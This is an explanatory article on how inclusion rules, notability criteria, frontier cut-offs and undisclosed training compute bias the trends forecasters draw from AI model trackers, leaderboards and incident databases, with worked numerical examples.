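# Selection bias in the datasets used to forecast AI progress and risk

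## What selection bias does to a trend

Selection bias occurs when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the population an analyst uses them to represent. Forecasters of AI progress and AI risk run into it constantly, because nobody has a random sample of the world's AI models or of the harms that AI systems cause. They work from lists instead, and the criteria for including a case on a list can change the trend a forecaster sees in the data. The effect ranges from none to large, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell whether a trend is affected.

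### Where the numbers come from

Forecasts of computing power usually start from a model tracker, a dataset that lists AI models with facts such as release date, developer and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The tracker forecasters use most is *AI Models*, run by the research institute Epoch AI. It covers more than 3,500 machine-learning models from 1950 onwards, some of which the staff mark as notable for reasons such as citations, cost or number of users. A forecaster plots the logarithm of training compute against release date, fits a straight line, and extends it into the future.

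A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by test score or user votes. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by votes. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes, which it converts into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points in the week of 16–22 November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese news site IT之家. Forecasters typically take the best rating at each date and extrapolate from those ratings.

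For risk, the usual source is a database of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system is alleged or found to have caused harm. Databases differ on whether near misses count, and the AI Incident Database includes them. The public submits reports to it, mostly news articles, and human editors sort them into incidents. In September 2026, the newest case on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697. Analysts count the cases in each year and look at the slope. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts yearly counts of this kind from 2012 to 2024.

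### Population, inclusion rule, inclusion probability

The population is the full set of cases that a question concerns. An inclusion rule is a condition, written or unwritten, that a case must meet to enter the dataset. Arena, for example, has a written rule that a new model appears in the ranking only after it has gathered enough votes. The AI Incident Database has, in practice, an unwritten rule, because a harm is unlikely to enter unless somebody writes about it and somebody else submits the article. The inclusion probability is the chance that a given case in the population enters the dataset.

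Whether a dataset is biased depends on the question it is used to answer. A list of famous models may be close to complete for a question about famous models, but very far from complete for a question about the typical model that companies and universities trained in a given year.

Inclusion probability varies from case to case and over time. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation for its tracker, puts the delay before a model is added at a few days for the most prominent releases and up to several months for obscure ones. So a model released last month is less likely to be on the list today than an equally obscure model from two years ago.

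### Counts

Suppose there are *N* true cases in a year and each has an inclusion probability *p*. On average the dataset will then hold

recorded cases = *N* × *p*

Comparing two years means dividing one such product by the other, so the ratio of the records is the ratio of the true cases times the ratio of the inclusion probabilities. A growth rate is a ratio minus one, which gives

recorded growth = (1 + true growth) × (1 + growth in inclusion probability) − 1

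Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in one year and 1,300 in the next, and the share recorded in the database rises from 5% to 10%, perhaps because newspapers cover the subject more. The database then holds 50 cases for the first year and 130 for the second. Recorded harms have grown by 160%, while actual harms have grown by 30%.

If the share instead stays at 5% in both years, the records grow from 50 to 65. This 30% growth matches the true rate, even though the database misses 95% of what happened. A constant inclusion probability distorts the level but not the growth rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they compare harm between two periods, because stable biases cancel as long as the measurement method stays fixed.

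Our World in Data warns that its chart of AI incidents relies on media reports and so probably understates their number. This is the most common caveat about incident data, and it is no doubt correct, but an undercount changes the growth rate only if the share of incidents missed changes over time. Forecasters can't tell from the records alone whether that share is rising or falling.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online log of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, has 27 cases for 2024 and 80 for 2025. It states that these figures show what people noticed and wrote up. If an attack had the same chance of being noticed and written up in both years, attacks nearly tripled. If that chance nearly tripled, as it might have once security firms began looking for signs of AI use, attacks did not increase. Every combination in between fits the two counts equally well.

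Small changes at each stage of reporting can combine into a large change in the inclusion probability. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database (someone has to detect it, then recognise AI as its cause, and so on), with biases that multiply from one filter to the next. If the pass rate at each filter rises by a tenth, the inclusion probability rises by 77%.

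Selection bias can also make growth look slower than it is. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, that reporting to the AI Incident Database rises with public attention and may fall as AI becomes routine. If true harms grow by 30% while the probability that a harm is recorded drops from 10% to 8%, recorded harms grow by only 4%.

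Reporting lag, the delay between an event and its entry in the dataset, also lowers the trend by undercounting the most recent years, which matter most to forecasters. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's editors added a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. They also added an October 2024 knife attack on children in Zürich that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. These additions raised the totals for 2022 and 2024. A 2026 total compiled at the end of that year would not yet include such late additions, so comparing it with the 2024 total makes growth look smaller than it was.

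Extrapolation makes this worse, because an inclusion probability cannot go above 100%. In the invented example, extending the recorded growth of 160% a year for four more years gives a forecast of about 5,900 recorded cases. True harms, still growing at 30% a year, would by then number about 3,700, so the forecast has more records than there are events to record. The error is easy to see here because the true numbers are known. With a real database nobody knows them, and the same forecast might look sensible.

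### Truncation

When a trend tracks a value over time, such as training compute, rather than a count, selection bias distorts it mainly through truncation, the loss of all cases above or below some threshold in the quantity under study. For example, a list that includes only models above a certain size is truncated from below.

Let *y* be the logarithm (base 10) of a model's training compute, and let it follow a straight-line trend with some scatter:

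*y* = *a* + *bt* + error

Here *t* is the year, *b* is the true slope, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that only models with *y* above a floor *c* get onto the list. Models with a large positive error clear the floor easily and models with a negative error may not, so the errors among the listed models no longer average zero. Their average is σλ, and the mean on the list is

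observed mean = *a* + *bt* + σλ

The quantity λ is the inverse Mills ratio, φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)). Here α = (*c* − *a* − *bt*)/σ is how far the floor lies above the true mean, in standard deviations, φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and 1 − Φ(α) is the area under the curve to the right of α, which is the share of models that clear the floor. The ratio is close to zero when nearly every model clears the floor and large when few do.

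Suppose the true mean of log10 FLOP is 22 in year 0 and 24 in year 4, with σ = 1 and a floor at 23. The true slope is then 0.5 a year.

| Year | True mean | Share above the floor | λ | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 16% | 1.53 | 23.53 |
| 2 | 23 | 50% | 0.80 | 23.80 |
| 4 | 24 | 84% | 0.29 | 24.29 |
| 8 | 26 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 26.00 |

Between year 0 and year 4 the observed mean climbs from about 23.5 to 24.3, a slope of 0.19 a year instead of the true 0.5. These are logarithms, so the typical model's compute grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, but the observed slope implies a factor of only about 1.55. Extending the observed line to year 8 gives roughly 25.05, which is below the true mean by a factor of about nine in compute.

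In the table, the observed mean rises by 0.27 over the first two years and by 0.49 over the next two, although the true trend is a straight line. Anyone looking only at the list would see growth speeding up. This happens because the floor affects the observed mean less as the whole population moves above it.

The same floor distorts counts differently. If developers release 100 models every year, the list gains about 16 of them in year 0 and about 84 in year 4. So one inclusion rule, applied consistently, makes model size appear to grow more slowly than it does and makes the number of models appear to grow more than fivefold when it isn't growing at all. The constant-probability rule does not apply here, because the probability of inclusion rises as models grow past the fixed floor.

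Social scientists have known about this flattening for a long time. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, illustrate it by estimating the effect of education on income from a sample of people who earn less than $15,000. Well-educated people tend to earn more, so those left in the sample disproportionately earn little for their education, and the estimate understates the effect of schooling on income. Winship and Mare state that with a single explanatory variable, as in a plain trend over time, a cutoff like this biases the estimate toward a smaller slope. They add that selection in general can bias an estimate in either direction.

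One way for it to go in the other direction is for the floor to move. With a little calculus, the slope of the observed mean at any moment turns out to be a weighted average of two slopes, that of the true trend and that of the floor:

observed slope = (1 − *w*) × true slope + *w* × slope of the floor

The weight *w* equals λ(λ − α) and lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.80 in year 0 and 0.37 in year 4. A fixed floor has a slope of zero, so it lowers the observed slope. A floor that rises as fast as the true trend raises the observed level without changing the slope, which is the counterpart of a constant inclusion probability for counts. If the floor rises faster than the trend, the observed slope is too steep. Some datasets have moving floors, such as a list of the ten largest models at each date, so knowing that small models are missing isn't enough to tell the direction of the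 bias.

Real datasets rarely select models by a strict numerical cutoff. A model trained with more compute is more likely to attract attention and be added to a tracker, but it isn't certain to be. Winship and Mare find that this kind of selection, where a value affects the chance of inclusion without determining it, causes biases similar to those from a strict cutoff. Selecting by date is harmless if the trend is a straight line. If a tracker started in 2018 and included every model from then on, a line fitted to its data would have the right slope for those years.

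The economist James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) gives the standard account of why the fitted line goes wrong, treating the problem as one of a missing variable. The regression leaves out the σλ term, and because λ changes with time, the fitted slope absorbs part of its effect. Several correction methods start from the idea that if λ can be estimated, it can be put back into the regression.

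### Errors that look similar

Measurement error is a wrong value for a case that is in the dataset. Epoch AI's compute estimates, for example, might be off by a factor of 3 for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. If estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, in early and late years alike, the errors add noise to the trend without changing its slope, and more data reduces that noise. More data does not reduce selection bias. With the floor at 23, a list of a million models would estimate the slope between year 0 and year 4 more precisely, but it would still be 0.19.

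Errors in compute estimates can affect which models are included near a cut-off. An overestimate can add a model whose true compute is just below the cut-off, and an underestimate can exclude one just above it.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training, which researchers usually call contamination. Such a model belongs on the leaderboard, and its score correctly records how many questions it answered, but the score overstates how well it would do on questions it had not seen. Testing the model on new questions fixes this problem, but it does not help when a developer has tried twenty versions of a model and submitted only the best one, because that distortion comes from the nineteen versions the developer kept private.

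## Notability rules and frontier cut-offs in model trackers

Epoch AI's staff decide which models to record in their tracker and which of those to mark as notable. An analyst then decides which recorded models belong to the frontier, meaning the largest by training compute when released. Each of these decisions excludes some models before anyone fits a trend line. Epoch has changed its rules for both notability and the frontier since 2022.

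### How a model enters the tracker

Epoch AI's staff can only add models they come across. Epoch AI says they look in literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers, older datasets, news coverage, leading companies' releases, and tips from contributors, and run an automated Google search for new models every week. In early 2024 Epoch AI also paid people who reported missing models, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*, its manual for contributors.

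Most of these sources cover models that someone already thought worth citing or reporting, so a model without a paper, a press report or a high benchmark score is hard to find through them.

Epoch AI searches most thoroughly for the largest models. To find every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed all recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance). It also checked the top-ranked models on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It reviewed the other developers in its tracker more briefly.

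Once the staff have found a model, it must meet three basic conditions. It must have reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn from data, and somebody must have trained it. These conditions exclude very little. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of system does not qualify because nobody trained a model for it.

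When a developer releases several sizes of one model, the staff prefer to add the size that used the most compute, and add the others only if they are notable in their own right. This stops one design from counting several times, but it deliberately leaves out small models. The tracker misses more small models as developers release whole families of models more often.

### The notability criteria and how they changed

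Epoch AI classifies 1,128 of the 3,731 models in its tracker (30%) as notable, according to the latest version of its page about the tracker's records. A model qualifies by meeting any one of several criteria, which have changed over the years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published an early version of the dataset, with 123 "milestone" models, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The *Epoch Database Guide* has the criteria from early 2024, and Kumar and Manning (2025) list the April 2025 criteria in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The tracker's current documentation has the June 2026 criteria.

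| Criterion | 2022 | Early 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | none | none | over $1 million | over $1 million or at least 1% of the costliest model to date, whichever is greater |
| Use | deployed in a notable context | significant use | over 1 million monthly users | over 1 million monthly users |
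| State of the art | important advance | advance on a recognised benchmark | best performance, typically on a recognised benchmark | best performance, typically on a recognised benchmark |
| History | historical importance | historical relevance | indisputable significance | significance equivalent to the other criteria |
| Staff judgement | for models from 2020 on | none | none | for models as notable as the rest |

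The 2022 version was stricter in that a model had to advance the state of the art and also meet one of the criteria. It was looser for models from 2020 onwards, which Sevilla and colleagues chose subjectively because they found the criteria hard to apply. That period mattered most to anyone extrapolating the trend.

Epoch AI added the cost criterion between May 2024, when it published a list of criteria that did not include it, and April 2025. Between April 2025 and June 2026, it raised the citation bar from 1,000 to 5,000 and added the 1% clause. The tracker's published changelog has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions citations or cost, so the reason for the changes is unknown. One possible reason is that AI research has grown so much that a fixed bar of 1,000 citations would probably let in more papers every year.

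Epoch AI hasn't updated all of its own descriptions either. In November 2026 the FAQ on its main data page still gave the citation threshold as 1,000, and one answer left out the cost criterion. Researchers who rely on that page will describe the data incorrectly.

Epoch AI has left no public record of whether it reclassified older models when it made its notability criteria stricter. Its staff did review the notability column in October 2023 to look for models they had missed, and in 2024 a script updated the citation counts every month. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) started from 796 notable models, and there are now 1,128, but a rising total doesn't rule out that some models lost the label. Each record lists the criteria the model met, so comparing an old download of the dataset with a current one would settle the question.

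The measured growth in compute depends on whether older models kept their notable label when the citation threshold rose. If they did, a 2016 model with 2,000 citations is still notable, while a 2025 model that reaches 2,000 is not. Sevilla and colleagues point out that less-cited papers tend to involve cheaper experiments. The notable list would then include many small models from earlier years and few from recent ones, and compute would appear to grow faster than it did. Reclassifying every model under the new threshold would remove the 2016 model too and weaken this effect.

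### What each criterion favours

Citation counts favour older models and models described in published papers. Citations take years to accumulate, so a model released last month has almost none, however good it is. A commercial model that its developer announced in a press release usually has no paper to cite. Epoch AI takes its counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, or by hand from Google Scholar, and it has counts for only 1,484 of its 3,731 models.

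A model can qualify on training cost as soon as it is released, and this criterion favours large models by definition. Meta trained Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this cost $1.1 million, just above the minimum. A model trained on the same hardware with 10^23 FLOP would have cost around $140,000 and would have had to qualify another way.

A fixed dollar minimum gets easier to clear over time. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the most compute-intensive models grows by about 2.4 times a year, so a growing share of developers spend more than $1 million. The 1% clause addresses this by raising the minimum to 1% of the cost of the costliest model, but it only has an effect once that model costs more than $100 million. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4, the costliest publicly announced model up to the end of 2023, at $40 million.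 If the highest cost kept growing by 2.4 times a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have passed $100 million in about spring 2024. The minimum would have stayed at $1 million until then and risen about as fast as frontier spending since.

The clause is ambiguous, though, because the most expensive model "to date" could mean the most expensive when the model being assessed came out or the most expensive today. Llama 2-70B easily meets the threshold on the first reading, because 1% of GPT-4's cost was $400,000. It fails on the second, because the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars by September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Llama 2-70B would still be notable because it has nearly 17,000 citations, but a less famous model of the same size might not be.

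The threshold of one million monthly users favours consumer products. A large company's chatbot can reach it quickly, while a model that predicts protein structures or steers a robot almost never will.

A small new model usually qualifies only if the staff have good reason to believe it was the best in existence at a task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a record on a recognised benchmark, meaning one that has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. This favours established fields, because a new field may not have a recognised benchmark yet. The staff can make exceptions, as when they counted GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as state of the art after a comparison with other weather models on a database that is not a standalone benchmark.

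Historical significance is mostly judged in hindsight, from textbooks, reviews and citations in later notable models. Staff discretion is more useful for recent models. For example, staff might use it for a model that is unusually cheap to run for its performance but holds no record.

Together, the criteria make it much easier for a large new model to qualify than a small one. Epoch AI notes in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) that the yearly number of notable models with a known compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021. It attributes most of the fall to gaps in the data. Small models have to wait for citations or users, while the largest qualify at once through their cost and often their performance. Developers have also become more secretive about compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of the decline may be real.

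The same delay probably affects a widely quoted statistic from Stanford University's AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2025), that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. University models depend more on citations to qualify as notable than company models do, and those from 2024 had had little time to collect them. The cost criterion, which mostly helps companies, was also new. Some of the increase is probably real, because few universities can afford large training runs. If the delay explains part of it, the companies' share for 2024 should fall as university papers from that year gather citations.

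### How much of the field the tracker covers

Epoch AI considers its tracker's coverage most thorough for language and vision models from 2018 onwards, apart from the newest releases. As of June 2026, the tracker held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from this period. It held 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, a period for which Epoch AI calls its coverage fair. It had only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly ones that appear in textbooks and reviews. Specialised areas such as audio generation probably have worse coverage in every period.

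Most models in the tracker are not notable, and the documentation did not cover these models until July 2025. They are a mixed group. Epoch AI explains that it added some because its staff found them while studying algorithmic progress or AI for biology. The full dataset therefore partly reflects which subjects Epoch AI has chosen to research. A jump in the number of biology models, for example, could mean that the staff had done a project on biology.

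The May 2025 report gives the best measure of how many models the notability criteria exclude. The staff knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 (48%) were notable, and 84 (26%) were notable and also had a compute estimate. Since 324 was a minimum, the true shares were probably lower. At the time, 10^23 FLOP was about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, and according to the report, there could be four or more times as many models at that size as in the data an analyst would use.

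The comparison with Llama 2-70B helps explain the shortfall. A model just above 10^23 FLOP costs far too little to meet the cost criterion, so it must qualify through citations, users or a record. The report considers coverage of the largest models good, since their size alone makes them notable. The criteria therefore distort a count of mid-sized models much more than a list of the largest ones. Kumar and Manning, who fitted their own model to the notable list, consider their estimates for sizes well below the frontier likely to be too low.

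The compute trend for notable models at least appears stable. In 2022 Sevilla and his co-authors had compute estimates for 98 notable models released since 2010, and found growth of 4.4 times a year (95% interval 3.8 to 5.3). By May 2024 the institute had 333 estimates, and found growth of 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). However, the new models had to meet much the same criteria as the old ones, so the similar result only shows that it doesn't matter much which notable models the staff find first. It doesn't show what the trend would be for all models.

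### Choosing the frontier

Most forecasters want to know how large the largest models will be, so they fit their trend lines to frontier models only. They can pick these models in several ways, and the earliest methods relied heavily on judgement.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) used 15 models and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later analysis by Alex Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, and put the doubling time at more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues tested the OpenAI result on their own data and got 3.7 months from 31 models over almost the same period, so the small sample wasn't the main problem. When they extended the period to 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. The original analysis ended close to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero,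 which were unusually large for their time.

When selecting models, Sevilla and colleagues removed any whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published around the same time. This excluded 5 of the 123 models, often from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek. They kept unusually large models, but put those from 2016 on that were at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average in a separate group. Compute in this large-scale group doubled every 9.9 months, compared with every 5.7 months for the other models.

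The authors picked both sets of outliers by eye and then set the thresholds to match, so the thresholds don't provide independent support for their judgement. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.6 or 0.54 increased the doubling time of the large-scale group from 10.3 months to only 10.7 or 11.6 months, respectively. The authors said they weren't confident that large-scale models were a separate category.

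In May 2024 Epoch AI replaced this method with a running top 10. A model now counts as frontier if, when it came out, it was among the ten largest by training compute of all models released so far. Epoch preferred the new rule because it was simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. For models released between 2010 and May 2024, the change raised the estimated growth in frontier training compute from 3.7 to 5.3 times a year.

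Epoch AI has since narrowed its definition of a frontier model. Its data page used the top 10 in July 2026 and the top 5 in November. Its records page also uses the top 5 and lists 138 frontier models. A forecaster who quotes "Epoch's frontier models" therefore needs to give the date.

There are other options:

- A fixed floor includes every model above a set size. Epoch AI's large-scale models are those above 10^23 FLOP. In 2020 this meant something close to the frontier, since GPT-3, then the largest language model, used about 3 × 10^23. Today it includes many ordinary models. A fixed floor also flattens the trend through truncation.
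- A quantile rule takes the largest share of models in each period, such as the top 10%.
- A distance rule fits a line to all models and keeps those that lie furthest above it.

### How much the choice matters

The table shows how fast compute grew under the different rules in the institute's May 2024 analysis.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
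| Large-scale models, 2022 definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 |
| Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Running top 10 without two AlphaGo models | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Running top 10 with them | from about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Running top 10 language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

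The trend for notable language models is the outlier, at 9.5 times a year. The first of them were small compared with the largest models in other areas, such as games, and they caught up with the frontier around 2020. After that they could grow only as fast as the frontier, so anyone who extrapolated the steeper trend would have mistaken a one-off catch-up for lasting growth.

These figures also undercut the 2022 paper's argument that favouring notable models made growth look too slow. Sevilla and colleagues reasoned that notable models tend to be large, and that the largest models in their data were growing more slowly than the rest. When the largest models are defined as the running top 10, they grew faster than notable models as a whole between 2010 and 2024. Since about 2018 the two have grown at nearly the same rate, so favouring large models should have little effect on the recent trend.

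The number of models in the top group makes almost no difference to the measured growth in compute. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20, and growth between 2010 and 2024 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, with 5.32 for the top 5 and 5.27 for the top 10. The switch from a top 10 to a top 5 shouldn't noticeably change the growth rate, but it can affect other findings. When Epoch AI studied the causes of the growth, it attributed 48% to larger numbers of chips using the top 5, but 40% using the top 10.

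Cottier and colleagues ran similar tests on the cost of training. Of the 796 notable models, 276 had compute estimates and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Keeping only the running top 10 left 41 models. The cost of the hardware and energy used to train them grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 gave similar results, and Cottier and colleagues call the estimate "moderately robust" to the number chosen.

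Cottier and colleagues also compared the top-10 rule with other kinds of rules. Most gave similar growth, but keeping the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend gave slower growth. They explain that this rule imposes an artificially flat floor and leaves out many early models.

According to Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings, compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The analysis of what drives the growth, which covers frontier models of all kinds since 2018, found a factor of 4.2 a year, with 80% of its simulated estimates between 3.7 and 4.6. Both results are compatible with the range of 4 to 5 that Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

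In the same 2024 article, it checked that range against the largest models alone. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. If compute had grown 4 times a year from there, it would have reached 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10^25, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out with an estimated 5 × 10^25. Growth of 5 times a year would have given 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 on those dates, which is somewhat too high. This check depends on only three models, but it uses no list of smaller ones, so the notability criteria can't have distorted it much.

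### Why a top-N rule handles missing small models but not missing large ones

A running top-N rule counts a model as frontier if fewer than N models released by its release date used more compute. Omitting or adding models too small to qualify therefore doesn't change the list of frontier models. Cottier and colleagues prefer this rule because the dataset only needs to contain the frontier models themselves.

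Under a quantile rule, the cut-off moves when a tracker adds small models. Suppose the tracker has 100 models for a given year and the frontier is the top 10%, or ten models. If the staff add 100 small models, the top 10% becomes twenty models, and the cut-off drops to admit the next ten largest. Epoch AI's decision to include more models in its tracker would therefore move the frontier even though the large models were the same. A distance rule has the same weakness, because small models lower the line from which it measures.

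Omitting a large model lowers the frontier recorded in a top-N list. The list loses that model's data point, and later, smaller models move up one place in the ranking, so a model that should have been eleventh can enter the top 10.

The effect of missing models on the fitted trend depends on which year they are missing from. Suppose the frontier grows fivefold every year and a forecaster fits a line to five yearly averages. If the largest models of the final year are missing, so that the recorded average for that year is a fifth of its true value, the fitted growth falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6. The same gap in the first year raises it to about 6.9, and in the middle year it has no effect on the growth rate.

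The tracker's coverage is thinner before 2018, and the newest models are the most likely to be missing or to lack a compute figure. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the data for that year looked incomplete.

The estimated recent growth in compute depends on a judgement about whether to include two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These Go-playing systems from DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games, unlike most modern models. Epoch AI leaves them out, which is defensible. Including them lowers compute growth in the running top 10 since about 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Extrapolated over five years, the two rates give compute estimates that differ by more than a factor of three.

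The other case concerns Google, which trains many of its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Removing the models that relied on these estimates left 22 of the 41 frontier models and raised the growth in cost from 2.4 times to about 3 times a year. The removed models had uncertain rather than unknown costs, and some of the change may come from the cost estimates. Still, removing one large developer's models changed the trend more than any change in N did.

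Each error matters more when N is smaller. If the staff greatly overestimate a model's compute, that model keeps a real frontier model off the list until enough larger models come out. One such error takes up a tenth of the places in a top 10 and a fifth in a top 5.

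## Undisclosed training compute and unreleased models

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish about their models, which leaves two kinds of gaps in model trackers. If a developer announces a model but discloses little about its training, the tracker lists it without a compute figure, and it drops out of any compute trend. If a developer never announces a model, the tracker doesn't list it at all. Outsiders can often estimate a missing compute figure from other details, but only if they know the model exists.

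### Models with no compute figure

Epoch AI has training compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its tracker (38%). Many of the rest are obscure, and coverage is better among the models that forecasters use. In 2023 there were 70 notable base models (models from a new training run rather than further training of an existing one), and Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of them (63%).

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the tracker's documentation, describes two main ways of working out compute when the developer hasn't published it. One uses hardware and training time:

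compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. The other method counts the operations that the training required. For a language model this comes to roughly

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Parameters are the values that a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

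Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B to estimate its training compute in two ways. Training took about 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The two estimates differ by only 9%.

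Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations when it can, because estimating it from hardware usually involves a guess about utilisation. Many developers don't give enough detail for either method. Epoch AI knows the number of parameters for 64% of the models in its dataset, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%.

If a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from studies of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume an answer. The method will also overestimate a developer's compute if that developer gets better scores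 from the same compute than the developers who disclose theirs. To limit this problem for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better.

Estimates can fill in undisclosed training compute, but they are uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, so Epoch AI gives it its lowest confidence rating. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on compute for its video model Hailuo 02.

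### Why the gaps are probably not random

The size of a training run affects how much a company wants to keep it secret, so compute figures are probably "missing not at random", meaning that the chance a figure is missing depends on the figure itself. If developers left out figures by chance, the models with figures would be a fair sample, and the gaps would only make a trend less precise.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. Google told them that exact FLOP figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach. A company risks more by disclosing such details about one of the world's best models than about an ordinary one. Wan and colleagues also noted that the models with the highest compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers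 that disclose the least.

In academic research, large training runs may instead be disclosed more often than small ones. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) measured how much extra compute improves computer vision models, using 151 models from 2012 to 2021. It included only models with enough reported information to estimate their compute. Besiroglu and his coauthors suspected that researchers with large training runs were more likely to report this information and also took more care to use their chips efficiently. If so, compute would look more productive than it is.

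Besiroglu and colleagues expected this bias to be small, for several reasons. Leading machine-learning conferences require or encourage authors to report their hardware, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks about it on a mandatory checklist. Researchers mostly train their models with the same few software packages, so they probably use their chips about equally well. The team also had two methods of estimating compute, which let it include more papers. Compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000 across the dataset, far more than any difference in efficiency.

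These arguments are good for conference papers on computer vision but much weaker for the frontier models of 2026, because companies can launch products without submitting papers to conferences. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 scored zero on all nine of the transparency index's questions about compute. The wide range of compute values doesn't help either if the missing models are at the top of the range.

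If small models were more likely to lack a training compute figure in the 2010s, and large models are more likely to lack one now, growth in compute looks slower than it was. These omissions raise the average for the early years and lower it for recent ones. Epoch AI's estimates for leading models should fill some of the recent gap.

### Whether companies disclose less than before

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company discloses. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. On compute, Wan and colleagues gave the average company 26% of the available points. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists four topics on which the whole industry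 is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' effect on society.

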